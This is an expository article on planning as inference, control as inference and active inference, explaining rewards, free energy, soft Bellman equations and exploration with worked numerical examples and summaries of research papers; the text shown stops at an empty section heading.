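# Goals as preferred predictions: active inference, planning as inference, and machine desire

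## Rewards, models and prediction errors

Planning as inference is the idea that an agent, meaning any animal or program that senses and acts, can work out what to do by reasoning about probabilities. The agent supposes that it has already reached its goal and infers which actions would most probably have led there. Two research programmes have built theories on this idea. Control as inference comes from machine learning and robotics, and treats rewards as evidence that the agent's actions have to explain. Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and his colleagues proposed it as a single account of perception and action. It has no separate quantity for reward. Instead, a goal is an observation that the agent predicts, and the agent acts to make the prediction come true. On this view, thirst would be something like a firm but currently false expectation of having drunk.

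Both theories take their problem from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from reward. Most of their mathematics comes from Bayesian statistics.

### States, rewards and values

The standard problem in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which includes everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. It takes an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that is high for good outcomes and low for bad ones. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

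In reinforcement learning, a *policy* usually means a rule that gives an action for every state. In active inference, it usually means a sequence of actions that the agent considers as a whole. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active inference* that the two meanings coincide when the sequence is one action long. Papers from the two fields that seem to disagree about policies may be using the word differently.

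An agent that cared only about its next reward would do badly at anything that takes patience. Reinforcement learning therefore scores a policy by its *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with each one shrunk a little for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to get there and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The shorter route therefore has the higher return. The *value* of a state is the average return an agent gets if it starts there and follows a given policy. The value of an action is the average return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards.

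This approach assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Murphy remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Sajid and colleagues call the notion of reward circular because, for example, someone goes to the café because coffee is rewarding, and the evidence that coffee is rewarding is that they go to the café. The complaint is fair, but it may also apply to predictions, since one could infer a person's "expectation of coffee" from the same trip.

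Real agents rarely see the whole state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees a door, but it could see the same view from several places, each of which calls for a different turn. In a *partially observed* decision process, a hidden state produces an *observation*, possibly noisy or incomplete, and the agent has to choose based on that observation. Ideally, the agent keeps a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and updates it with every observation. The belief state holds everything in the agent's history that matters for its next choice. But exact solutions take too much computation for all but small problems.

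Because a belief state represents the agent's own uncertainty, the agent can also act just to gain information, such as by walking to the corner to find out which corridor it is in. The common engineering shortcut is to use a neural network with a memory of past observations. Murphy notes that such networks typically don't plan information-gathering actions, because they don't represent uncertainty explicitly.

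### One fork, two kinds of control

Suppose a rat stands at a fork in a maze. The left arm holds cheese, which is worth 4 to the rat, and the right arm holds sugar water, worth 3. The rat can choose between them in two different ways.

*Model-free control* means choosing by stored values that the rat has learned by trial and error. The best-known recipe is Q-learning. For every pair of a state s and an action a, the agent stores one number, Q(s, a), as its running estimate of that action's value. After each step it corrects the estimate:

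Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. The expression in square brackets is the *reward prediction error*, which is what the agent got, plus what it now expects to get, minus what it had expected. With η = 0.5, estimates that start at zero, and an episode that ends at the food, three visits to the left arm raise its estimate to 2, then 3, then 3.5. Three visits to the right arm raise its estimate to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. The rat goes left because the left arm has the higher estimate, and it has stored nothing about cheese.

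The middle term in the brackets passes credit for a distant reward back to earlier steps. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 at the far end and γ = 0.9. In the first episode, the final step gets a value of 1. In the second, the step before it gets 0.9, and in the third, the step before that gets 0.81. The agent learns these values without having to remember the whole walk.

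*Model-based control* means choosing by predicting consequences. The rat has a model of the maze (left leads to cheese, right to sugar water) and knows what each food is worth to it at the moment. For longer problems it builds a tree of possible futures and adds up the rewards along the branches:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

In this equation R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over every possible next state, weighted by its probability. The equation resembles the bracket in the Q-learning update because both methods are meant to find the same values. Q-learning replaces the weighted sum with the next state that actually occurred, so it doesn't need a model.

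The difference shows when something changes. Suppose an experimenter lets the rat eat cheese in another cage and then makes it ill, so that cheese becomes worthless to it. At the fork, the model-based rat predicts 0 for left and 3 for right, and immediately turns right. The model-free rat still has values of 3.5 for left and 2.625 for right, so it turns left. It switches to right only after one bad visit lowers its value for left to 1.75.

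Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe these as two ends of a spectrum and link the model-based end with what psychologists call goal-directed action and the model-free end with habit. Psychologists test for the difference in nearly the way just described. They train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the animal keeps pressing while no food arrives. An animal acting on its goal presses less, but one acting from habit keeps pressing. *Motivational control of habits*, a preregistered brain-imaging study, treats the same insensitivity to changed rewards as the hallmark of a habit.

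Neither kind of control is better in every case. A stored value takes almost no computation to use, but it takes a lot of experience to learn and becomes outdated when circumstances change. A tree search uses experience efficiently and adapts to changes immediately, but it soon needs more working memory than is realistic.

A model-free learner corrects its estimate when a reward differs from it. A model-based learner has to correct its model, which requires a second kind of prediction error that measures how improbable the new state was, whether or not a reward came with it. Dolan and Dayan call this the *state prediction error*. It is related to the quantity that active inference starts from.

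### Surprise and free energy

A *generative model* is a probability model of how hidden states of the world change and produce observations. In the simplest case it has two parts: a prior P(s), which says how probable each state was before the agent looked, and a likelihood P(o | s), which says how probable an observation o is in each state. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each state once the observation is in:

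P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / P(o)

Suppose a radiator is on or off with equal probability, and a sensor reads "hot" with probability 0.9 when the radiator is on and 0.2 when it's off. The overall probability of "hot" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. When the sensor reads "hot", the probability that the radiator is on rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818.

The *surprise* of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. For "hot" that is −ln 0.55 = 0.598 nats, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. An observation with probability 1 has a surprise of zero, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Surprise in this sense need not involve feeling startled. It also depends on the model, so an agent with a different model could compute a different surprise from the same reading.

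To get P(o) the agent had to add up over every hidden state. With two states that's trivial. With all the states that could lie behind a retinal image it is hopeless, and this is the reason for bringing in free energy. The agent gives up on the exact posterior and keeps an approximate belief, q(s), which it can adjust. (Papers on active inference usually write it with a capital Q, which invites confusion with the stored values of Q-learning.) To say how far one distribution lies from another, statisticians use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

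D[q ‖ p] = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. In the radiator example, it is 0.260 from a 50/50 belief to the exact posterior and 0.219 in the other direction. Some later disagreements about goals depend on which distribution goes first.

*Variational free energy* is then

F = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / P(o, s) ) = D[q ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

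where P(o, s) is the likelihood times the prior. The first form contains nothing that the agent can't compute. The second form, which Sajid and colleagues derive from it, shows why it's worth computing: free energy equals surprise plus the gap between the agent's belief and the exact posterior. Since the gap can't be negative, free energy is never below surprise.

An agent that sees "hot" and keeps its 50/50 belief has a free energy of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.10) = 0.857, which is the surprise of 0.598 plus the gap of 0.260, allowing for rounding. The agent can reduce its free energy by revising its belief. As q moves towards 0.818, the gap closes and free energy falls to 0.598. It can't fall further this way, because changing the belief doesn't change how probable the reading is under the model.

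Sajid and colleagues also write the same quantity a third way, as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the reading. The 50/50 belief has zero complexity, so its whole 0.857 comes from inaccuracy. The exact posterior has a complexity of 0.219 and an inaccuracy of 0.379, which again add up to 0.598.

The other way to lower free energy is to act on the world so that the sensor reads something else. Here the textbook gloss ("change your mind or change the world") needs some care:

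| Belief that the radiator is on | Reading | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | hot | 0.857 |
| 0.818 | hot | 0.598 |
| 0.5 | cold | 1.263 |
| 0 | hot | 2.303 |
| 0 | cold | 0.916 |

If the undecided agent switches the radiator off until the sensor reads "cold", its free energy rises from 0.857 to 1.263. Acting does reduce free energy for an agent that is certain the radiator is off and cannot revise that belief. Its free energy is 2.303 while the sensor reads "hot", and it can lower this to 0.916 by switching the radiator off. If it could revise its belief, it could reach 0.598 without acting. So free energy drives action only when something keeps a prediction fixed despite the evidence. In active inference, that something is *precision*, the confidence attached to a prediction or a signal. An agent's *prior preferences* are the predictions it keeps fixed about its future observations.

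The radiator example leaves out how an agent chooses between actions, which requires scoring observations it hasn't made yet. Active inference scores them with a related quantity called expected free energy. The example also leaves out the old worry that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there.

### Beliefs that behave like desires

The two agents at the radiator differ in what philosophers call *direction of fit*. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, so if I believe that the radiator is off and it is on, my belief should change. A desire has the opposite direction. If I want the radiator off and it is on, nothing is wrong with my desire, and the radiator should change. Building on this distinction, the *Humean theory of motivation*, named after David Hume, holds that action needs both a belief and a desire, and that no desire reduces to a belief.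 Knowing where the switch is won't move someone to use it if they don't care whether the room is warm. Active inference seems to challenge this theory directly, because the stubborn agent reaches for the switch even though its model contains only probabilities. A Humean can reply that a "belief" that doesn't yield to evidence, and that makes the agent change the world to match it, is really a desire.

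That exchange also bears on machines, even ones as simple as a thermostat. If an artificial agent acts only to make its predictions come true, does it want anything, or does the mathematics make talk of wanting unnecessary? A more technical question about the rat at the fork is whether one calculation really covers both the animal that relies on stored values and the animal that looks ahead, or whether two separate mechanisms merely share a notation. And since a theorist who can choose the agent's predictions freely can probably fit some set of them to any behaviour, it is unclear whether the framework explains what agents do or only redescribes it.

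## Planning as inference with rewards as evidence

The simplest form of planning as inference needs no rewards. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, starts from a generative model of states and adds the agent's actions as hidden variables, each with a prior probability. Conditioning on reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps then raises the probability of the actions that usually lead to it, much as the reading "hot" raised the probability of "radiator on".

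This works for goals that an agent either reaches or doesn't. It has no obvious way to represent the preferences of the rat at the fork, which would like cheese most but would also be fairly happy with sugar water. To cover such cases, a theory has to turn amounts of reward into evidence, which control as inference does with an exponential function.

The exponential has a history in control engineering. The Kalman filter, a method for estimating the hidden state of a system from noisy measurements, uses almost the same equation as the optimal controller. An engineer can turn one into the other by exchanging some matrices and reversing time, provided the system is linear, the noise Gaussian and the costs quadratic. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov explained why this translation fails for other systems and proposed a different one. In his version,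 the probability of the future measurements, given the present state, is proportional to exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected cost from that state onward.

Todorov's translation covers only control problems in which the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state and is penalised for departing from how the system would move if left alone. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen probabilities and those of the uncontrolled system. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) rewrites this whole class of problems as the minimisation of one such divergence. It then applies approximate inference to instances of a block-stacking task and a cooperative multi-agent game that are too complex for exact computation. *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* (Toussaint, 2009) offers inference as an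 alternative to the Bellman equation for explaining goal-directed behaviour in general.

### The optimality variable

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, put these results into a single derivation, which most later work takes as its starting point. It adds one variable to the Markov decision process at every step. This *optimality variable*, written O, equals 1 if the step counts as optimal and 0 if it doesn't, and its probability depends on the reward:

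p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp( r(sₜ, aₜ) )

A probability can't be more than 1, so the rewards can't be positive. Levine points out that this is a mild condition, because subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward doesn't change the problem. At the fork, this changes the reward for cheese from 4 to 0 and the reward for sugar water from 3 to −1. Going left then counts as optimal with probability 1, and going right with probability e⁻¹, or 0.368.

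No agent ever observes O. The designer makes it up and then tells the agent to reason as if O had turned out to be 1 at every step. Levine admits that the formula may look arbitrary and defends it by what follows from it. Probabilities of separate steps multiply, while rewards add up, and the exponential converts one into the other. The probability of a whole trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions), given that every step was optimal, is therefore

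p(τ | O = 1 throughout) ∝ [ p(s₁) Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ] × exp( Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

The square brackets hold the probability that the world would produce those states in response to those actions. If the world is deterministic, this probability is the same for every possible trajectory, so the trajectory with the highest total reward is the most probable, and the probability of the others falls exponentially as their total reward decreases. Levine also assumes that all actions are equally probable beforehand. This loses no generality, because a designer can build any other prior into the reward. The rat's posterior probability of going left is then 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.731.

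So the rat doesn't always go for the cheese. It goes for the sugar water about one time in four.

### Passing messages backward

Listing every trajectory would take too long, so the agent works backward from the last step. For each state and action it computes a *backward message*, β(s, a), which is the probability that every step from now to the end counts as optimal if the agent takes action a in state s. At the last step this is exp(r). At any earlier step it is exp(r) times the average message of the possible next states, where a state's message is the average of β over the actions available there.

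Taking logarithms makes this look familiar. Levine writes Q(s, a) for the logarithm of β(s, a) and V(s) for the logarithm of β(s), because the two behave like the values in reinforcement learning. In a deterministic world,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)
V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)
π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

where the sum runs over actions and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a. (The equal priors add only a constant, which drops out of the policy.) The first two lines together are the *soft Bellman equation* for a deterministic world. They differ from the ordinary Bellman equation in one place, where the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. When one action is much better than the rest, the two are nearly equal. The third line is a *softmax* policy, which picks better actions more often but gives every action some chance.

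Suppose the maze has an earlier junction, where the north corridor leads to the fork with cheese (4) and sugar water (3), and the south corridor leads to a fork with cheese (4) and an empty arm (0). An ordinary planner values both corridors at 4, so it has no preference between them. The soft values are ln(e⁴ + e³) = 4.313 for north and ln(e⁴ + e⁰) = 4.018 for south, so a rat that chooses by soft values goes north with probability 0.57.

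To explain this preference, Levine works out what the soft policy maximises. It is the policy whose trajectories have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior above, and minimising that divergence amounts to maximising

Σ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)) ]

Here H is the *entropy* of the policy, −Σ π ln π, which is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and largest for one that picks at random. This objective defines *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. The rat's expected reward is 3.731 at the north fork and 3.928 at the south fork, and its entropy is 0.582 at the north fork and 0.090 at the south. Adding reward and entropy gives soft values of 4.313 for north and 4.018 for south. The rat therefore prefers the north corridor, where it expects slightly less reward, because it has more acceptable actions there. Most people wouldn't call this solving the maze,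 but the randomness is useful to an agent that is still exploring.

A designer can tune the effect with a temperature α by setting the probability of optimality to exp(r/α). With α = 0.1, the rat at the fork takes the sugar water about once in 22,000 visits, and as α shrinks toward zero, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal one. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Discounting also has a probabilistic interpretation, since discounting by γ is equivalent to a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, of entering a state that the agent never leaves and that gives no reward.

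The same objective, expected reward plus entropy, links control as inference to free energy. Levine shows that it is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the log probability that every step was optimal. Its negative is an upper bound on the surprise of that event, which is a variational free energy, so an agent that maximizes the objective minimizes free energy. Active inference replaces the artificial optimality event with a prior preference over observations.

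### A gamble with known odds

So far the world has been deterministic. Now suppose the agent can choose between a safe option that gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.9, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes the safe option.

Conditioning on optimality favors the gamble instead. The safe option gets a message of e¹ = 2.718. The gamble gets 0.3 × e³ + 0.7 × e⁰ = 6.726, because the exponential weights a reward of 3 about twenty times as heavily as a reward of 0. (Subtracting 3 from every reward, so that the messages become true probabilities, shrinks both by the same factor.) The gamble's posterior probability is 6.726/(6.726 + 2.718) = 0.71.

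When the next state is random, applying Bayesian inference directly replaces V(s′) in the soft Bellman equation with ln E[exp V(s′)], where the average is over possible next states. Levine calls the result optimistic and says it leads to risk-seeking behaviour. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, call the problem *optimistic inference*. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, had already noted that this approach yields risk-sensitive control.

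The mistake is that assuming success changes the agent's beliefs about the dice as well as about its own action. Given success, the probability that the gamble paid out rises from 0.3 to 6.026/6.726 = 0.896. With those odds the gamble would be worth 2.688 on average. The calculation subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true odds to the altered ones, which is 0.782. That leaves 1.906, the logarithm of 6.726, which is still more than the safe option's 1.

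Levine describes this as an agent that believes it has some control over the world's dynamics and incurs a penalty for using it. That belief is true in Todorov's class of problems. If an agent could raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.896 for a penalty of 0.782, it would be right to take the gamble, but most agents can't change the odds.

The repair is to forbid it. Levine restricts the approximate distribution so that the next state always follows the true dynamics and only the policy can vary. Maximising the same objective under this restriction gives the general form of the soft Bellman equation:

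Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]
V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

The average is now an ordinary one. The gamble gets a value of 0.9, the safe option gets 1, and the softmax policy gambles with probability 0.475. That is still often, but the agent now gambles because it is random and the options are close, and a lower temperature removes the error:

| Rewards multiplied by | Probability of gambling, plain conditioning | Probability of gambling, dynamics held fixed |
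|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 1 | 0.712 | 0.475 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.269 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.00005 |

Larger rewards, or equivalently a lower temperature, make the repaired agent settle on the safe option and the unrepaired agent settle on the gamble. Lowering the temperature is the usual way to get from the soft theory back to ordinary planning, but it makes plain conditioning worse.

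Levine shows that the repair is a recognised kind of approximate inference, called structured variational inference, but finds it "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the simple graphical model. The departure seems to matter for the general claim that planning is inference. Conditioning on success with Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of the agent's actions and of chance events in the same way, so the modeller has to specify separately which of them the agent controls.

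An older construction, from Toussaint and Storkey's (2006) *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, avoids the exponential. It rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treats each one as the probability of a yes-or-no reward event. To handle rewards at many times, it uses a mixture of problems, each of which lasts a random number of steps T and can give a reward only at the end. If T has probability γᵀ(1 − γ), the probability of the reward event is exactly 1 − γ times the policy's expected discounted return. Maximizing the probability of the reward event therefore also maximizes expected discounted return, with no optimism. In the gamble example, the reward event has probability 0.333 for the safe option and 0.3 for the gamble.

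Toussaint and Storkey search for that policy with expectation maximisation, which alternates between inferring the hidden states and actions under the current policy and adjusting the policy to fit. On a 100 × 100 maze with noisy moves, the method needed fewer evaluations of the maze's dynamics than two standard planning algorithms, and its policies agreed with theirs wherever the agent was likely to go. They caution against making much of this result, because the savings came from knowing the starting point and ignoring parts of the maze that the agent couldn't usefully reach. With exact inference, their algorithm is effectively policy iteration, a standard method, so its main advantage is that it can use approximate inference where exact inference is impossible.

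They also criticise Attias for fixing the number of steps in advance and for choosing the most probable sequence of actions, which need not give the highest expected reward.

### Which inference is planning?

Attias, Toussaint and Storkey, and Levine all call their methods planning by inference, but the methods compute different things. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) clarifies the differences by writing each kind of inference as an optimisation problem. In every case, the agent looks for a distribution q over states and actions that maximises the sum of two terms. One term measures how well q fits the dynamics and the rewards. The other favours higher entropy, and is the only term that differs between kinds of inference.

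| Type of inference | What it computes | What entropy it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | a total over all actions and outcomes | actions and outcomes |
| Planning | the best rule for reacting to each state | outcomes, given the last state and action |
| Marginal MAP | the best fixed sequence of actions, totalled over outcomes | outcomes, given the whole sequence of actions |
| MAP | the single most probable course of events | none |

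Maximum a posteriori (MAP) means most probable after conditioning, and MAP inference scores a plan by its single most probable way to succeed. If one plan can succeed in ten ways with probability 0.09 each, and another in one way with probability 0.2, MAP inference picks the second, although the first succeeds nine times in ten. Marginal MAP adds up the ten ways and picks the first plan. But it chooses a fixed sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a door is on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4, and the rat will see which before it has to turn. Turning left is the best fixed plan and succeeds with probability 0.6, but a rat that looks first always succeeds.

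The planning weighting accounts for the agent's ability to observe the state before acting. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that maximising with this weighting gives the exact value of the best policy, and that in an ordinary Markov decision process the resulting messages are those of the Bellman equation. They also prove that MAP never scores higher than marginal MAP, which never scores higher than planning, which never scores higher than marginal inference without a prior over actions. In a deterministic world the first three are equal, because the agent has no uncertain outcomes to react to. Marginal MAP is therefore the best of the common substitutes for planning, but it is intractable even in simple problems where planning is easy.

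The weighting doesn't by itself cure the optimism in the gamble. What it maximises is

(1/λ) ln E[ exp(λ × total reward) ]

where λ sets the appetite for risk. With λ = 1, the gamble scores 1.906 against the safe option's 1, exactly as before. With λ = 0.1 it scores 0.998, and as λ approaches zero the score approaches the expected reward of 0.9. The framework therefore separates two faults that plain conditioning mixes together, the taste for long shots and the failure to react. Nuijten and colleagues describe the planning correction as the answer to optimistic inference and carry it over to active inference, but in this gamble it would also take a small λ or fixed dynamics.

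To test how much the choice of inference matters, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small random planning problems, each with an all-or-nothing reward at the end. They varied how random the dynamics were and compared each method's result with the exact optimum. Their own method, *value belief propagation*, approximates planning inference in problems whose states have many interacting parts. When the dynamics were highly random, it beat all the other types of inference, including those computed exactly. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. They almost coincide with planning inference in that case, so computing them exactly can give better results than approximating planning inference.

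A second experiment tested reactivity by letting the agent give up some reward to reduce its need to react to the environment. Value belief propagation didn't make this trade and earned a reward of 1. A strong planner based on marginal MAP did, because its plans could not react, and earned 0.33.

The third test used six domains from the 2011 international probabilistic planning competition, with ten problems in each. In the four domains that are almost deterministic, the new method was competitive with the best existing ones. In the other two (a version of the Game of Life and a computer network that an administrator has to keep running), it clearly outperformed the marginal MAP planner. None of the six is as random as the synthetic problems in which the method dominated, so the evidence for a large advantage comes from small artificial problems.

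Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues say that Toussaint and Storkey's method is exact but is better called planning as learning, because it adjusts the model's parameters, which inference leaves fixed. The distinction is partly a matter of words, but it shows how much the claim that planning is inference depends on what counts as inference.

### An agent that doesn't know its environment

Unlike the gambler, who knew the odds, an agent in reinforcement learning usually has to discover them. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that the standard form of control as inference ignores the agent's *epistemic uncertainty*, the kind that more experience would remove. The standard form exponentiates the agent's average estimate of each reward, so it treats an action that certainly gives a reward of 0 the same as one that is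 equally likely to give 2 or −2.

In their main example, an agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N each give 0.999. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, so a single try reveals which. The agent should try action 2 first. If it gives 2, the agent keeps choosing it and has lost nothing. If it gives −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with choosing action 1, and switches to action 1 from then on. The average loss, called *regret*, is 1.5.

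*Soft Q-learning*, the learning algorithm derived from the standard form, estimates a reward of zero for action 2 and about 1 for each of the others. With ten actions, it tries action 2 about once in 25 choices at a temperature of 1, and about once in 200,000 at a temperature of 0.1. Its regret grows linearly with the number of actions at the best temperature, and typically exponentially at others.

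O'Donoghue and colleagues compare it with *Thompson sampling*, an old method in which the agent draws one possible environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a whole episode as if it were real. Its average regret here is 2, however many actions there are. They also test *K-learning*, which O'Donoghue had introduced earlier and they reinterpret as a correction to control as inference. K-learning exponentiates each possible value and then averages over the agent's uncertainty, instead of exponentiating the average value. At a temperature of 1, action 2 gets a score of ln((e² + e⁻²)/2) = 1.325, which is higher than action 1's score, and the regret is at most 2.2.

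This is the same optimistic averaging that went wrong in the gamble, but here the agent needs it. A gambler with known odds faces the same bad bet every time, whereas an agent that tries an unknown action suffers a bad result once and can keep benefiting from a good one. So optimism helps when the agent can resolve the uncertainty by acting, but the standard form misplaces it by applying it to known odds.

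The same thing happens in a larger test called DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. Only the bottom right corner gives a positive reward, and each move to the right carries a small penalty, so an agent that explores by moving at random needs exponentially more episodes as the grid grows. Thompson sampling and K-learning coped with larger grids, but soft Q-learning didn't, whether the methods used tables of values or small neural networks.

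O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that algorithms from the standard family are often easy to implement and can perform extremely well where exploration isn't the difficulty. They also accept that the "probabilities" can serve as dummy variables that help to derive an algorithm. The objection therefore seems decisive against reading control as inference to mean that the softmax policy is what a rational agent would believe about its best action. It has much less force against someone who only wants a good learning rule.

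K-learning still uses one temperature for everything, and O'Donoghue and colleagues left open how to scale up their correction. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) redefines the optimality variable so that a state and action are optimal if the best policy would reach that state and take that action there. Since the agent doesn't know its environment, it doesn't know the best policy either, and this event has an ordinary probability given what the agent has seen so far. The definition no longer uses the exponential of the reward or pretends that success has been observed. Rewards affect the agent's beliefs only as evidence about its environment.

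The clause about reaching the state can make exploration much faster. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of ten rooms. In each of the first nine, it can leave the corridor with no reward or move on for a tiny penalty. The last room gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. Moving on is therefore the best action with probability 0.5 in each of the first nine rooms. An agent that flips a fair coin in each of them, as soft Q-learning does, reaches the end about once in 512 attempts. But if moving on was right in the first room, the last room must give 1, so moving on is right in every later room too. An agent that takes this into account flips one coin and, if it moves on, continues to the end, so it gets there in two attempts on average.

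Computing the new probability exactly is intractable except in small cases. Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate it with VAPOR, an optimisation problem in which every local optimum is global. They prove that VAPOR's regret stays within the best known bounds for Thompson sampling and K-learning, under the usual assumptions about bounded rewards and independent priors. They also prove that Thompson sampling draws from exactly this probability. Like maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, VAPOR includes an entropy bonus, but the bonus has a separate weight for each state and action, which shrinks as the agent learns about them. Standard maximum-entropy reinforcement learning keeps the weight constant, so its agent continues to act randomly even when it has nothing left to learn.

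On DeepSea, VAPOR learned fastest of the methods compared as the grid got deeper, ahead of Thompson sampling and K-learning. The team also tested VAPOR-lite, a simplified version that works with neural networks, on 57 Atari games. It needed about half as many frames to reach the peak score of the same agent without an entropy bonus, and about two thirds as many to reach the peak score of the agent with a fixed bonus. VAPOR-lite leaves out the entropy over which states the agent visits, and it sets the weights directly from estimated uncertainty instead of solving for them as VAPOR does. The Atari result is therefore good evidence for tying the agent's randomness to its uncertainty, but weaker evidence for the exact theory.

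## Preferred observations and expected free energy

Active inference drops the made-up optimality event of control as inference and writes the goal into the agent's generative model, as the probability of what the agent will observe. Friston and his colleagues have done this in two different ways. In their early work, the agent has fixed expectations about how it will move and acts to fulfil them. In their work since 2015, the agent compares policies by their *expected free energy*, a score that favours both preferred observations and learning.

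### An agent that expects to succeed

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) set out to teach an agent skilled behaviour without using reward. They start from the free-energy principle, which describes any system that persists as minimising variational free energy. An animal persists only while it keeps to a small range of states, as a fish does by staying in water, so on average it has to avoid states that are improbable for it. It can do this by reducing free energy, which it can compute.

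Friston and colleagues report that when friends hear that organisms minimize surprise, they ask whether they should just find a dark room and stay there. Friston and colleagues answer that people do this when they go to bed, but that anyone who didn't get up would eventually be surprised by dehydration. This answer works only if the agent's model already treats dehydration as improbable, so the model has to include something like the animal's needs from the start.

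The 2009 agent's model predicts how its sensations will change and contains no actions. The agent's actions reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses, as with the stubborn agent at the radiator. In a small demonstration, the model was a Lorenz attractor, a set of equations whose solutions loop for ever without repeating. The real environment had no such dynamics, and an agent that did nothing would have come to rest. But the researchers gave the expected motion a very high precision (a standard deviation of about 0.0003), so the agent couldn't revise its predictions to fit a motionless world. Instead, it moved itself along the attractor and kept to its path when they pushed it with random forces.

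Their main test was the mountain-car problem, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a car has to park on top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to back up the opposite slope and use the momentum.

The researchers first added forces to the landscape that depended on the car's position and velocity, and used a numerical optimiser to adjust them until a car with no driver would end up at the parking place. The car rolls away from the goal, comes back and climbs the hill by itself. They then put the agent in the car for 16 runs, with the agent unable to act. In each run a random force pushed the car away, and the agent sensed how it returned. From this it learned the parameters of the motion, and so came to expect that cars roll to the top of the hill.

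Finally, the researchers removed the extra forces, stopped the learning and switched action on. The car no longer moved as the agent expected, so the agent used the engine to remove the error. It backed away, drove up the hill, and then kept applying a little force to stay there. A simulated wind made almost no difference, because the agent didn't expect wind and counteracted it. When the researchers lowered the precision of the agent's expectations, the agent first rocked the car back and forth more than necessary, then got stuck in a repetitive movement at the bottom, and eventually let the car sit still. The researchers compare this with the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease.

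Friston and colleagues conclude that they didn't need reward, value or utility. That is true of the agent, but an optimiser found the route up the hill by adjusting the landscape, using a probability distribution centred on the parking place. They acknowledge that the adjusted environment encodes an implicit cost function, and that they made things easy by giving the agent the correct form of the equations. The simulation is good evidence that expectations can drive skilled action, but as a solution to the mountain-car problem it is closer to copying a demonstration.

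Later agents found the run-up themselves. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2012), Friston and Ao gave the agent a cost function, and it reached the goal almost immediately. The agent in *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* (2019), by van de Laar and de Vries, looks 20 steps ahead and infers that it should go left before it accelerates to the right. In both cases the designer still has to supply the goal.

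To look ahead, an agent needs a model that includes its own actions. Friston, Samothrakis and Montague introduced such a model in 2012 by moving the theory to partially observed decision processes and treating actions as hidden states that the agent infers. They made reward part of the agent's prior beliefs about the states it would pass through and end up in. The theory still lacked a reason for the agent to seek information.

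### Scoring a policy before trying it

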